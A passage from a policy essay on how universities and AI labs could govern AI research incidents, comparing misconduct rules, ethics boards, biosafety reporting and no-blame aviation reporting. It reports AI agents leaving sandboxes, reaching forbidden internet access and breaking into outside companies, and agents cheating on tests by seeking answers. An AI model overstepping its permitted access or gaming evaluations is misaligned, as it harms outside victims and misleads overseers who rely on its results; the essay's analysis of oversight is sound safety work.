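But the student's case would probably never get that far. Nobody made up data, distorted results or copied another person's work, so the allegation would fail the first test at the assessment stage. The research integrity officer would have to document the reasons and could then close the file. The definition does not cover unintended harm to outsiders, however serious. Zurich's negligence standard is more promising, although a university would still have to decide that running an agent with too few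 safeguards violates good *scientific* practice.

Even if the case went ahead, the investigation would have to focus on individuals. Only an individual can be accused, and the committee writes a separate report on each one, stating whether that person committed misconduct. AISI's incident had several contributing conditions, and Anthropic's July cases arose from a misunderstanding between two companies. A committee could establish these causes and still have to report that no individual committed misconduct. It would have to explain that conclusion in detail, but the regulation would not require it to recommend how to prevent another incident. A university can choose to add such recommendations, as Zurich did for the professor it cleared.

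The confidentiality rule for misconduct inquiries does not require a university to hide that an incident took place. It protects the identities of the accused, complainants and witnesses until the university makes its final decision, along with any records that could identify research subjects. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Confidentiality* (2026) explains that each institution decides who needs to know these identities and may correct unreliable published data while a case is still open. A university could therefore warn a hacked company without naming the student involved. In a small research group, however, describing the experiment may identify the person who ran it, and a cautious lawyer may advise against disclosure.

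The slowness of misconduct proceedings is a more serious problem. In the 2026 cases, institutions usually told the victims within days of recognising a serious incident, whereas a misconduct case could take 300 days to reach a finding. An emergency provision in the regulation requires the university, from the assessment onwards, to notify the Office of Research Integrity immediately if public health or safety is at risk, if research should stop, or if someone may have broken the law. However, this notice goes to a federal office, not to the victims.

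The regulation also does not protect everyone who reports an AI incident. It prohibits retaliation against anyone who makes a good-faith allegation of research misconduct or cooperates with a case. A technician who reports that an agent has reached the open internet is not alleging fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and would have to rely on some other whistleblower rule.

### When an AI incident does involve misconduct

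A misconduct inquiry fits well when someone misrepresents the research. If a group reports that its agents stayed inside the sandbox in all 200 runs, but omits three runs in which they left it, the group has falsified its results. Other laboratories might copy the sandbox because they trust the paper. The inquiry can secure the original transcripts, compare them with the published figures and have the paper corrected, even if the omission turns out to be an honest mistake.

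Reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task, can lead to the same offence. A researcher would be misrepresenting the result if they knew that agents had gone looking for the answers to a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and still published the score as a measure of the model's skill. HHS's definition of recklessness could also apply to a researcher who knows that agents often cheat on a test and publishes their scores without checking any transcripts. The agent cannot be the accused, and an investigation would have to establish what the researcher knew.

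Concealment is harder to classify. A researcher who deletes transcripts and writes in a progress report that nothing unusual happened has falsified the research record, because progress reports are part of it. A researcher who tells nobody and publishes nothing false may have broken university rules, and possibly the law, but has not clearly committed falsification. Under the regulation, deliberately destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the researcher had already been told of the allegation. HHS lets institutions draw the same conclusion in other circumstances, but a researcher who deleted files before being told can more easily claim to have been clearing disk space, an argument that institutions can avoid by sequestering records early.

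### What an ethics board can do

Part 93 leaves the treatment of human subjects to other rules. In the United States the main one is 45 CFR Part 46, which requires an ethics board, called an institutional review board, to review most federally funded research on people. The board can refuse to approve a study and can suspend one that is causing unexpected serious harm. The university must also have written procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others" to the board, university officials and the federal government.

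The words "or others" extend the duty to bystanders. If researchers were studying how volunteers work with an agent and the agent attacked an outside company, the researchers would have good reason to report the attack as an unanticipated problem. But the student's hacking exercise has no volunteers, so the board would never have reviewed it and the reporting procedure would not apply.

An ethics board cannot be relied on to take such a case, because it is debatable whether the agent created research subjects by accident. Under Part 46, a person can become a subject when an investigator obtains information about them through an interaction and then studies it. AISI, for example, arguably did this when it kept and analysed the records of its agent's argument with Demir, the student in Texas. A university could plausibly reply that it was studying the model and not the person.

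### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The best-documented university case shows how limited an ethics committee's powers can be, even when the subjects are plainly people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports 13 accounts, based on the researchers' statement, and The Decoder reports 1,783 comments in total. The members did not know they were arguing with AI or taking part in a study.

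Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. They also used a separate AI model to guess members' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to that model falsely stated that the members had given informed consent.

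The forum's volunteer moderators made the complaint to the university and asked it to block publication. They had learned of the experiment only after the researchers finished collecting data. An account in the AI Incident Database describes more than a month of exchanges between the moderators and the researchers before the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April 2025.

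The university's ethics committee had anticipated the problem. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) quotes a university spokesperson as saying that the committee reviewed the study in April 2024 and considered it "exceptionally challenging". The committee gave the researchers legally non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers later admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unworkable.

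The moderators also alleged, as quoted in Search Engine Journal, that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to arguments personalised for each member, without consulting the committee again. If so, the committee never assessed the most intrusive part of the experiment. A US board would ordinarily have to approve such a change in advance.

The university told the moderators that it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It described the risks as minimal and the insights as important. It also said that it had no power to block publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate anyway. The researchers then chose not to publish. The ethics committee announced that it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and said it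 was preparing legal demands. The university also promised a detailed investigation, but no outcome appears to be public, and it has declined to name the researchers or their department.

The university described the risks as minimal, which is hard to accept. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said that a study without consent should carry only everyday risks, have no workable alternative and promise enough knowledge to justify it. Researchers should also inform participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, and that the researchers should have obtained the moderators' permission. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy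 of the forum's posts without experimenting on its members. That method is safer, but it cannot show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

The Zurich committee did not need to foresee the false identities, which Hurst conceded an ethics committee might have missed. Following the platform's rules, as the committee advised, would have prevented the experiment in the form it took, but the committee could not enforce its advice. A misconduct inquiry under Part 93 would not have made up for that lack of power, because deceiving research subjects does not falsify the results.

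### The security office, the funder and the remaining gap

The information security office would probably respond fastest when an agent attacks outsiders. It can cut off the agent's network access, preserve logs and speak to the victim's security staff in terms they understand. But its main job is to protect the university's own systems, and it may consider an incident closed once they are safe. OpenAI resumed testing once it had rebuilt its package server, only days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A university security office would be even less able to judge whether an experiment should restart, because it would not normally have reviewed the design.

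A funder has power over the research itself. In misconduct cases, the Office of Research Integrity can alert the relevant health agencies at any time so that they can take interim action, and HHS can later suspend or end the grant. In other cases, a funder's powers depend on the terms of the grant, and it may not learn of an incident until the next progress report. It also has no authority over projects it doesn't fund, and a student who runs a released model on a personal account may have no funder.

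The gap is widest when the agent harms an organisation and the study has no human subjects. Suppose the student's agent breaks into a small company's server and deletes customer records. The research integrity officer finds no falsified data and closes the case. The ethics board has never heard of the study, and a company is not a human subject. The biosafety committee deals with hazardous organisms, not software. The security office disconnects the agent and confirms the university's own network is safe. Each office has done its job, but none clearly has the duty to tell the company, find out why the agent broke in, or check whether other groups on campus use the same faulty sandbox.

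## What can AI researchers learn from biosafety incident reporting?

If the student in that example had been working with a dangerous virus, the university would have had a committee to approve the experiment, an official to investigate accidents and a deadline for reporting them to the authorities. In the United States, these requirements come mainly from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which makes them a condition of its research funding. Its current rules, the NIH Guidelines, cover research with recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA and RNA that scientists have joined together or made.

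NIH is replacing the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, contains a draft policy for all biomedical laboratory research with organisms, toxins and similar materials that could harm people. NIH planned to publish the final version in autumn 2026 (NIH, 2026). The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines are still in force.

### Approval before the experiment

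Biologists rate the organism and the laboratory separately. Risk groups, numbered 1 to 4, describe how ill the organism makes people, how easily it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, set increasingly strict requirements for the laboratory's ventilation, protective equipment and working practices. The numbers often match, but the right level also depends on the experiment. Work that turns a liquid culture into an airborne mist may need stricter containment than work that keeps the same organism in a closed dish.

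Under the draft policy, the lead researcher assesses the risk and proposes a level of containment. An institutional biosafety committee then makes its own assessment and examines the facilities, procedures and staff training before it approves the work. The committee needs at least five members, including two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. Approval lasts up to three years, and researchers must return to the committee before making any change that could affect the risk. If an organism is too new to have a recommended level, NIH decides. The committee also adopts emergency plans for spills and releases.

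An institution with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or 4 must appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratories, investigates incidents and reports serious problems to the committee. Institutions without such an officer must give these duties to another official.

### Deadlines for reporting

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Department of Agriculture run jointly, also has its own reporting rules. It regulates a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin. Canada requires every laboratory licensed to handle human pathogens and toxins to report incidents to the national public health agency.

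| Rules | What triggers a report | First notice | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines (current) | Significant problems, violations, and research-related accidents and illnesses | Immediately for a clear exposure at level 2, or a clear or potential exposure at levels 3 and 4; otherwise within 30 days | No required format |
| NIH draft policy | Confirmed or potential infections; releases that could endanger the community; any incident at levels 3 and 4; exposures at level 2 that need treatment specific to the organism; any violation of the rules | Within 24 hours | Full report within 30 days, later published |
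| Federal Select Agent Program | Theft, loss or release of a listed organism or toxin | Immediately | Standard form, due within seven days |
| Canada | Exposures and other incidents at licensed laboratories | Without delay | Report on causes and corrective action |

An exposure is contact with an organism that could cause an infection, for example through a needlestick or a splash. All these rules require a report of a serious exposure before anyone knows whether the person will fall ill. The Select Agent Program counts an event as a release if it exposes a worker or if the organism gets past the primary containment barriers. Early reports allow exposed workers to take antibiotics before symptoms appear.

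Some notices also go to local authorities. Boston University's *Incident Reporting Requirements for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires the same reports to go, by the same deadlines, to the city's public health commission, which is responsible for the people living nearby.

Under the draft policy, universities would report fewer minor incidents to NIH but publish far more incident reports. At levels 1 and 2, an animal bite or a cut that needs only first aid would be reported to the university's committee instead of NIH. The university would have to post every incident report on its website, including those not sent to NIH. According to NIH (2026), the public can currently obtain incident reports through freedom of information requests.

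### What the reports show

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Of the releases, 231 (85%) exposed laboratory workers. Employers gave 945 people medical monitoring or treatment, and nobody fell ill. In 2020, the program counted 158 releases, and the share involving exposure was also 85% (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022).

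Most of the increase came from laboratories that had not registered with the programme, whose reports rose from 89 to 190. These laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received care in 2024. Many are clinical laboratories that come across a dangerous organism in a patient's sample, and staff may work with it on an open bench before anyone has identified it. Anthropic's testers were in a similar position when they ran agents in environments they wrongly believed had no internet connection.

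*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 185 incident reports and confirmed 71 exposure incidents, which affected 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected infections. The rate was 67.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences, compared with 55.5 for 2016 to 2023, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) confirmed 63 exposure incidents for that year, about half of them at academic institutions.

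Infection is rare even over a longer period. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024, of whom 96.6% did not develop an infection. A system that recorded only infections would have included roughly one affected person in 30. Canada also collects reports of incidents that exposed nobody. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 355 of these between 2016 and 2022, almost as many as the 361 confirmed exposures.

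Canadian laboratories gave an average of 2.35 root causes for each exposure incident in 2024. The commonest were:

- human factors, in 62% of incidents;
- written procedures that were wrong, missing or not followed correctly, in 38%;
- equipment, in 34%;
- training, in 32%.

"Human factors" covers both deliberate short cuts and honest mistakes, so the figure cannot show how often anyone was at fault. An AI laboratory that designs its own incident form should record short cuts and mistakes separately. When laboratories reported what physically went wrong, they most often cited a problem with a procedure, followed by needles and other sharp objects. The Select Agent Program lists typical causes, such as spills, needlesticks and animal bites, but does not count how often each occurs.

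### What the reports miss

The true number of incidents is probably higher than the number reported. Tran and colleagues accept that laboratories may under-report, but say they cannot estimate by how much. They also think the recent rise in reported incidents in Canada may partly reflect greater familiarity with the reporting system, which would mean earlier counts were too low.

From 2016 to 2023, academic laboratories averaged 107 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences, while private companies averaged a suspiciously low 11.5. Companies may do less hazardous work under each licence, or they may report a smaller share of their incidents. In 2024, company incidents affected four people on average, twice the figure for all sectors, possibly because companies mostly report the larger ones. Tran and colleagues instead suggest that more people were sharing the task or working nearby.

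Reports also arrive late. Canadian law requires notice "without delay", yet the median gap between an exposure incident and its report was five days in 2024, the shortest since 2020. In the United States, members of the public can report concerns about listed organisms confidentially to two federal inspectors general. Together, the two have received at most five reports a year since 2015. People may have few concerns, or few may know about the service or trust it.

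### Anthrax at the CDC in 2014

In June 2014, a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria. A scientist treated samples of bacteria, including anthrax, with a chemical meant to kill them. A culture plate showed no growth after 24 hours, so the laboratory passed the material to colleagues at a lower biosafety level, who handled it without the protection that live anthrax requires. On 13 June, staff found bacteria growing on the plate, which had stayed in the incubator about a week longer than planned.

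CDC announced on 19 June that it was monitoring or treating about 75 employees who might have had contact with live anthrax. None fell ill, and the agency later judged that exposure had been very unlikely. In a report published that July, CDC identified the lack of an approved, written study plan as the main cause. No senior scientist had reviewed the experiment. The laboratory had relied on a method that nobody had shown to kill anthrax spores, and had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked.

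CDC acted on a possible exposure without waiting for symptoms, as the reporting rules are meant to ensure, but it discovered the mistake by luck. A reviewer who asked for proof that the chemical worked could have prevented the incident; a reporting deadline could not have. The same report also described how another CDC laboratory had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu strain. The recipient told that laboratory, but CDC's leaders did not hear of it for about six weeks.

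### A loose air hose in Wisconsin

The main question in the University of Wisconsin–Madison case of December 2019 was whether a trainee had been exposed to a virus. The journalist Alison Young described the case in *USA Today* in 2023. The hose supplying filtered air to the trainee's protective hood came loose in a high-containment laboratory while colleagues were taking samples from ferrets. The experiment used an altered H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The university quarantined the trainee, then ended the quarantine after deciding that no exposure had occurred. It told NIH in February 2020, about two months after the incident. The trainee did not fall ill.

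NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022) explains that the Guidelines require immediate notice of an "overt or potential exposure" in a high-containment laboratory. The university decided that there had been no exposure, and therefore that it had nothing urgent to report. It may have been right about the medical risk, but it had a conflict of interest, and NIH could not check its decision for two months. The draft policy would remove most of this discretion because it covers any incident at levels 3 and 4, including equipment failures in which a backup system worked.

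OpenAI's on-call staff made a comparable judgement when they let the run behind the 27 June alert continue. In both cases the physical facts were clear, but people disagreed about what they meant. A reporting rule for AI should therefore depend on something staff can observe, such as an agent reaching a machine outside its permitted list, and not on their opinion of how dangerous it was.

### What AI laboratories could adopt

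AI laboratories could copy the biosafety practice of rating the hazard and the containment separately. One scale would describe what the model can do, such as its skill at hacking. The other would describe the test environment: which networks the model can reach, whether its filters are on, and whether anyone is watching as it runs. A committee using both scales would have made AISI explain in writing why it was justified in testing highly capable models with reduced safeguards and an open internet connection.

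Approvals for AI would need to expire much sooner than in biology. A three-year approval would not have helped AISI, whose judgement about internet access went out of date as models improved. The committee should review an experiment again whenever it involves a new model, a new tool or a change in network access. The safety officer's inspections would also be useful. A simple check for a working internet connection before each series of tests would probably have revealed the fault in the environments that Irregular supplied to Anthropic and Meta.

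The most valuable idea to borrow is reporting exposures before they cause harm. In AI, an exposure occurs when an agent reaches, or has an open path to, an outside system that its operators meant to keep it away from. Staff would report this to a safety officer at once, even if the agent appeared to have done nothing. The officer could then warn the system's owner, who could replace passwords and check logs, much as an exposed worker takes antibiotics. Under this rule, OpenAI's staff would have had to report the forbidden internet access they saw in May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. AI laws set their own thresholds for when a laboratory must also tell the government.

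Some of these reports would be false alarms. After follow-up, Canada ruled out 31 of the 102 exposure incidents reported in 2024. That rate seems tolerable for internal reports, which take little effort to file and close. It would be less tolerable if every report stopped a laboratory's work for days, because staff would then have a reason not to file.

A named safety officer would also help an organisation pass on warnings internally. At OpenAI, an officer who received every such warning would have had a better chance of connecting the June alert with the July outage. At a university, the officer could take on duties that no existing office clearly has, such as warning the victim. NIH's draft expressly allows an institution to give its biosafety committee work outside the policy. But few biosafety committees could assess an AI agent, so a university would do better to set up a separate committee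 modelled on its biosafety committee.

NIH's way of enforcing its rules would be harder to copy. NIH can require committees because it funds research, but the companies behind most of the 2026 incidents do not depend on public grants. Canada's system is a better model for these companies because it ties the duty to report to a licence that every laboratory needs, whoever funds it.

### Where the comparison fails

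Biologists have lists of organisms sorted by risk group, but AI researchers have no agreed equivalent for models. A model's danger also depends on its tools, instructions and filters, so the same model may need a different rating when these change. Biology has a partial answer to this problem. Under the draft policy, an organism missing from the list is not automatically treated as harmless, and scientists who combine genetic sequences from several organisms must start by assuming that each will work as it did in its original host. An AI laboratory could similarly assume that a new model has at least the abilities of its predecessor until tests show otherwise. American policy on the most dangerous biological research is also moving away from lists. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a policy released in July that replaces a limited list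 of pathogens with a judgement about the possible consequences of the research.

Software is also harder to track than pathogens. A laboratory can detect a stolen vial by counting its stock, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory cannot reveal the theft. Pathogens also multiply, but they need a host or a growth medium, whereas an agent with access to an outside server can copy files there in seconds. Even inside the laboratory, staff may have to contain several copies or versions of the software, and OpenAI at first overlooked one after the Hugging Face attack.

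The hardest problem in adapting biosafety reporting to AI is that people outside the laboratory may be harmed without noticing. An infected technician develops a fever and sees a doctor, who can ask about work, whereas the hacked companies that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. The people at risk in a biology laboratory are also usually its own staff, whom the employer can find and examine: technicians made up 77% of those affected in Canada in 2024. An AI laboratory may have to use its records to identify the outsiders its agent contacted. Biosafety rules offer little guidance on that search. AI investigators do have transcripts, however, whereas an accident in a biology laboratory may leave only people's memories.

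### Committees that review their colleagues

Critics of local oversight object that biosafety committee members approve their own colleagues' work. The members often know the applicant, and the institution that appoints them benefits from the grant. Their incentive to be lenient continues after an accident, because the committee that approved the experiment also reviews what went wrong. Two outside members do not remove this problem, since insiders can outvote them.

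Defenders of local committees can point to several safeguards. Under the draft policy, members must stay out of decisions on projects they take part in or have a financial interest in. NIH, not the local committee, decides the riskiest questions about containment. CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements* says that institutions must publish the approved minutes of every committee meeting held since 1 June 2025. Local members also know the building, the equipment and the habits of the staff, unlike a distant regulator.

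These safeguards are reasonable for routine work, but the US government no longer relies on them alone for the most dangerous experiments. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises the July policy, which bans federal funding for research whose risks to society outweigh its benefits and provides for an independent body to review potentially dangerous work. Outside control also has drawbacks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad categories will impede work on infectious disease.

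The objection is stronger at an AI company, where committee members would be employees judging tests that their employer needs before it can release a product. There is also no funder to take over the riskiest decisions. Publishing the committee's minutes would help, although the company would want to remove commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker. An internal committee could still approve ordinary tests in sealed environments, but people outside the company should approve any test that combines reduced safeguards with access to the live internet.

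## Does no-blame reporting work, and where should it stop?

Biosafety rules can require a technician to report a needlestick injury, but the technician may be the only person who knows about it and may keep quiet for fear of losing their job. No-blame reporting is meant to remove that fear.

### How American pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn all the pilots at other airlines.

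The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating a reporting programme in 1975 and asking NASA to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, but NASA cannot. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency put NASA in charge to keep everyone involved anonymous and so bring in more information. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and says that nobody has breached their confidentiality under NASA's management.

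Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA handles it in four steps:

1. Staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it to the FAA and either the Department of Justice or the accident investigators, with the names still attached.
2. For all other reports, staff put a time stamp on the identification strip, the part of the form with the reporter's details, and return it to the reporter. They keep no copy, but can contact the reporter with questions before they send it back.
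3. They delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
4. Specialists analyse what remains. According to NASA, they include retired controllers and mechanics as well as active and retired pilots.

The stamped strip is the reporter's proof of having filed. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. However, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

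- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

This protection is much narrower than "no-blame" suggests. It does not cover deliberate violations or accidents, and does not replace any report that other rules require.

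NASA's aviation safety program now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by Wiles, quotes a federal notice that gives a round figure of 100,000 a year. Since 1976, the program has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It therefore depends on people filing many reports that lead to no immediate action.

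### Medicine and software

American hospitals have had a similar channel since Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send incident reports and its analysis of them to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that the federal government has approved. A patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain this material or use it in court, and the hospital may not punish an employee for a good-faith report. The patient's medical record has no such protection, so the lawyer can still use it to show what happened. A similar law for AI could protect an engineer's written account of a mistake without protecting the agent's transcript.

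Software companies use a less formal method, the blameless postmortem, a written review that looks for faults in the system and does not assign personal blame. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in 2012. Engineers involved in an outage explain what they did, saw and expected, without fear of punishment. Google's 2016 handbook on running reliable systems tells reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The review ends with a list of repairs and who is responsible for making them.

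This method suits faults such as an internet connection that two companies each thought was closed. It is less suitable when somebody may have lied, because the reviewers have agreed in advance to assume good intentions. It also protects staff less than ASRS does, because their employer receives the report and can go back on its promise not to blame them if the incident becomes embarrassing.

### Where just culture draws the line

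The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents, argued in 1997 that staff must be able to trust their employer with honest mistakes and know what behaviour it will not accept. This is the basis of just culture, which protects honest error but not recklessness or concealment. Reason recommended a substitution test, in which investigators consider whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the person achieves little, because the next person would probably make the same mistake.

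In the early 2000s, David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, popularised three categories of behaviour in American hospitals: human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. *Just culture in healthcare settings* (McKay, Innes and Hope, 2025) uses the same categories. The examples below apply them to an AI laboratory.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip | Support the person and fix the system | A researcher mistypes an address in the list of machines an agent may reach |
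| At-risk behaviour | A risky habit whose danger the person does not see, or believes is justified | Coach the person and remove the reason for the habit | A team never checks a supplier's assurance that a sandbox is sealed |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk | Discipline | A researcher knowingly opens a forbidden connection to finish a test sooner |

Concealment needs separate treatment because it can follow any of these. If a researcher mistypes an address and then deletes the transcript, the deletion is much worse than the original error. ASRS discourages delay by withholding its protection from anyone who misses the 10-day deadline.

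The categories are hard to apply fairly. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* warns that people judge the same behaviour differently depending on how badly the event turned out. This is a particular danger in AI because two researchers may leave the same connection open, and one agent may ignore it while the other breaks into a company. The researchers took the same risk, and an investigator should judge both by what they knew at the time.

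The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that where the line falls matters less than who draws it. Managers usually draw it, even when their own deadlines encouraged the risky habit. *Restorative Just Culture* criticises the flow charts that hospitals use to decide who is culpable, which typically lead to warnings or suspensions. Its restorative alternative, which Dekker helped develop, is based on three questions: who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. These questions suit AI incidents because they cover victims outside the institution, whom the three-part classification leaves out. They are less help in deciding whether a reckless researcher should keep running experiments. A laboratory could use both approaches, provided someone outside the researcher's chain of command decides what counts as reckless.

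### What the evidence shows

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected to find fewer drug errors in better-led hospital units. The study covered eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units every day, and collected confidential reports. They found that the rate of preventable or potential drug injuries ranged across units from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. A survey of 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists asked about their units.

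Contrary to expectation, units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had *more* detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Edmondson's explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to report mistakes. Two further results support this:

- For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.
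- A second researcher, who had not seen the error or survey data, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception.

Edmondson studied only eight units and acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. It therefore cannot show that open units are safer, but it does show why a low count is hard to interpret, since the teams that most need to improve may report the least. Even so, regulators in England have used incident reports to assess hospitals (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*). If an AI regulator ranked laboratories with fewer reports as safer, it would reward those that made the least effort to find incidents.

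The evidence that reporting reduces harm is weak. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some cases in which hospitals changed their procedures after reports, but little evidence that patients did better or that the hospitals' culture changed. It also found no strong evidence that reporting systems work better than other ways of finding errors. The systems are also expensive. One estimate cited in the review put the cost of England's national system at the equivalent of 1,184 health service employees who only fill in forms.

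Hospital staff often don't report incidents, and the reports they do file often get no useful response. *Incident reporting systems* cites research in which only 15% of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts had also been reported. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed reports came with written advice on preventing a recurrence. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) describes under-reporting and a lack of feedback as continuing problems.

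Restorative methods have produced some encouraging small-scale results. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* describes a programme after which the average incident review made 3.9 recommendations, up from 1.9. This figure comes from only 19 reviews, and more recommendations do not necessarily mean fewer injured patients.

No-blame reporting has a better reputation in aviation. NASA says ASRS contributed to several important changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. But NASA also says that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Better aircraft, better training and many other improvements also made flying safer over the same 50 years, and no comparable country went without them, so there is no control group.

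The case for no-blame reporting in AI is therefore mainly that it reveals problems. That is still a strong reason to try it, because most of the delay in the 2026 incidents came before anyone had recognised them. Stavropoulou and colleagues suggest that reporting works better when there are explicit criteria for what counts as an incident and when clinical teams run the system instead of a central department. Having teams run their own system conflicts with the independence that makes ASRS trustworthy. A laboratory could reconcile the two by letting an outside body receive confidential reports while the research teams remain responsible for the repairs.

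### Can a blameless company excuse itself?

When Anthropic disclosed its first three intrusions in July 2026, it said that many factors had contributed. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture". In context, this meant Anthropic would not argue with its supplier, Irregular, about who was to blame for the open internet connection. That was useful because both companies needed to change their checks.

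Critics can object that an institution which excuses its staff may also excuse itself, by describing a harmful decision as a lesson for everyone and moving on. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, a favourable conclusion for a company that sells the model. It later withdrew some of the claims about the models' beliefs that had supported this view. In September, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had neither released the logs the Texas congressman requested nor said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

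The objection is a sound reason not to let blameless reviews replace outside accountability, but institutions can still protect staff. ASRS shields individual reporters from penalties while the FAA continues to regulate aviation, and American hospitals can still face lawsuits based on their medical records. Similarly, an AI company could promise not to punish an engineer who reports leaving a connection open, and still have to compensate the victim, hand over the transcripts and answer to a regulator.

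Protecting individuals while holding the company accountable is harder near the top, because executives make decisions on the company's behalf. An engineer who misreads an alert should have personal protection, but an executive who decides to resume testing before anyone understands an incident is exercising the company's authority and should have to justify that decision publicly. Otherwise, protecting the executive would also shield the company from accountability for its most important decisions.

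Several people have proposed an ASRS for AI. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote a 2023 article in which the researcher Kris Shrishak called for voluntary, confidential reports of near misses, with limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party would hold the reports, as NASA does for the ASRS. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 96% agreed at least somewhat that leading laboratories should report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to one another.

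AI incident reports would be much harder to keep anonymous than aviation reports. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report without names could come from any of them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a description of the test or the model's behaviour may identify the company. The third party would have to remove more detail, which would make the reports less useful to other laboratories. An AI version of ASRS would work best for common faults, such as misconfigured sandboxes, and for near misses that nobody outside the laboratory noticed. As in aviation, events that harmed outsiders should go to a separate, mandatory system.

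### Whistleblowers as a fallback

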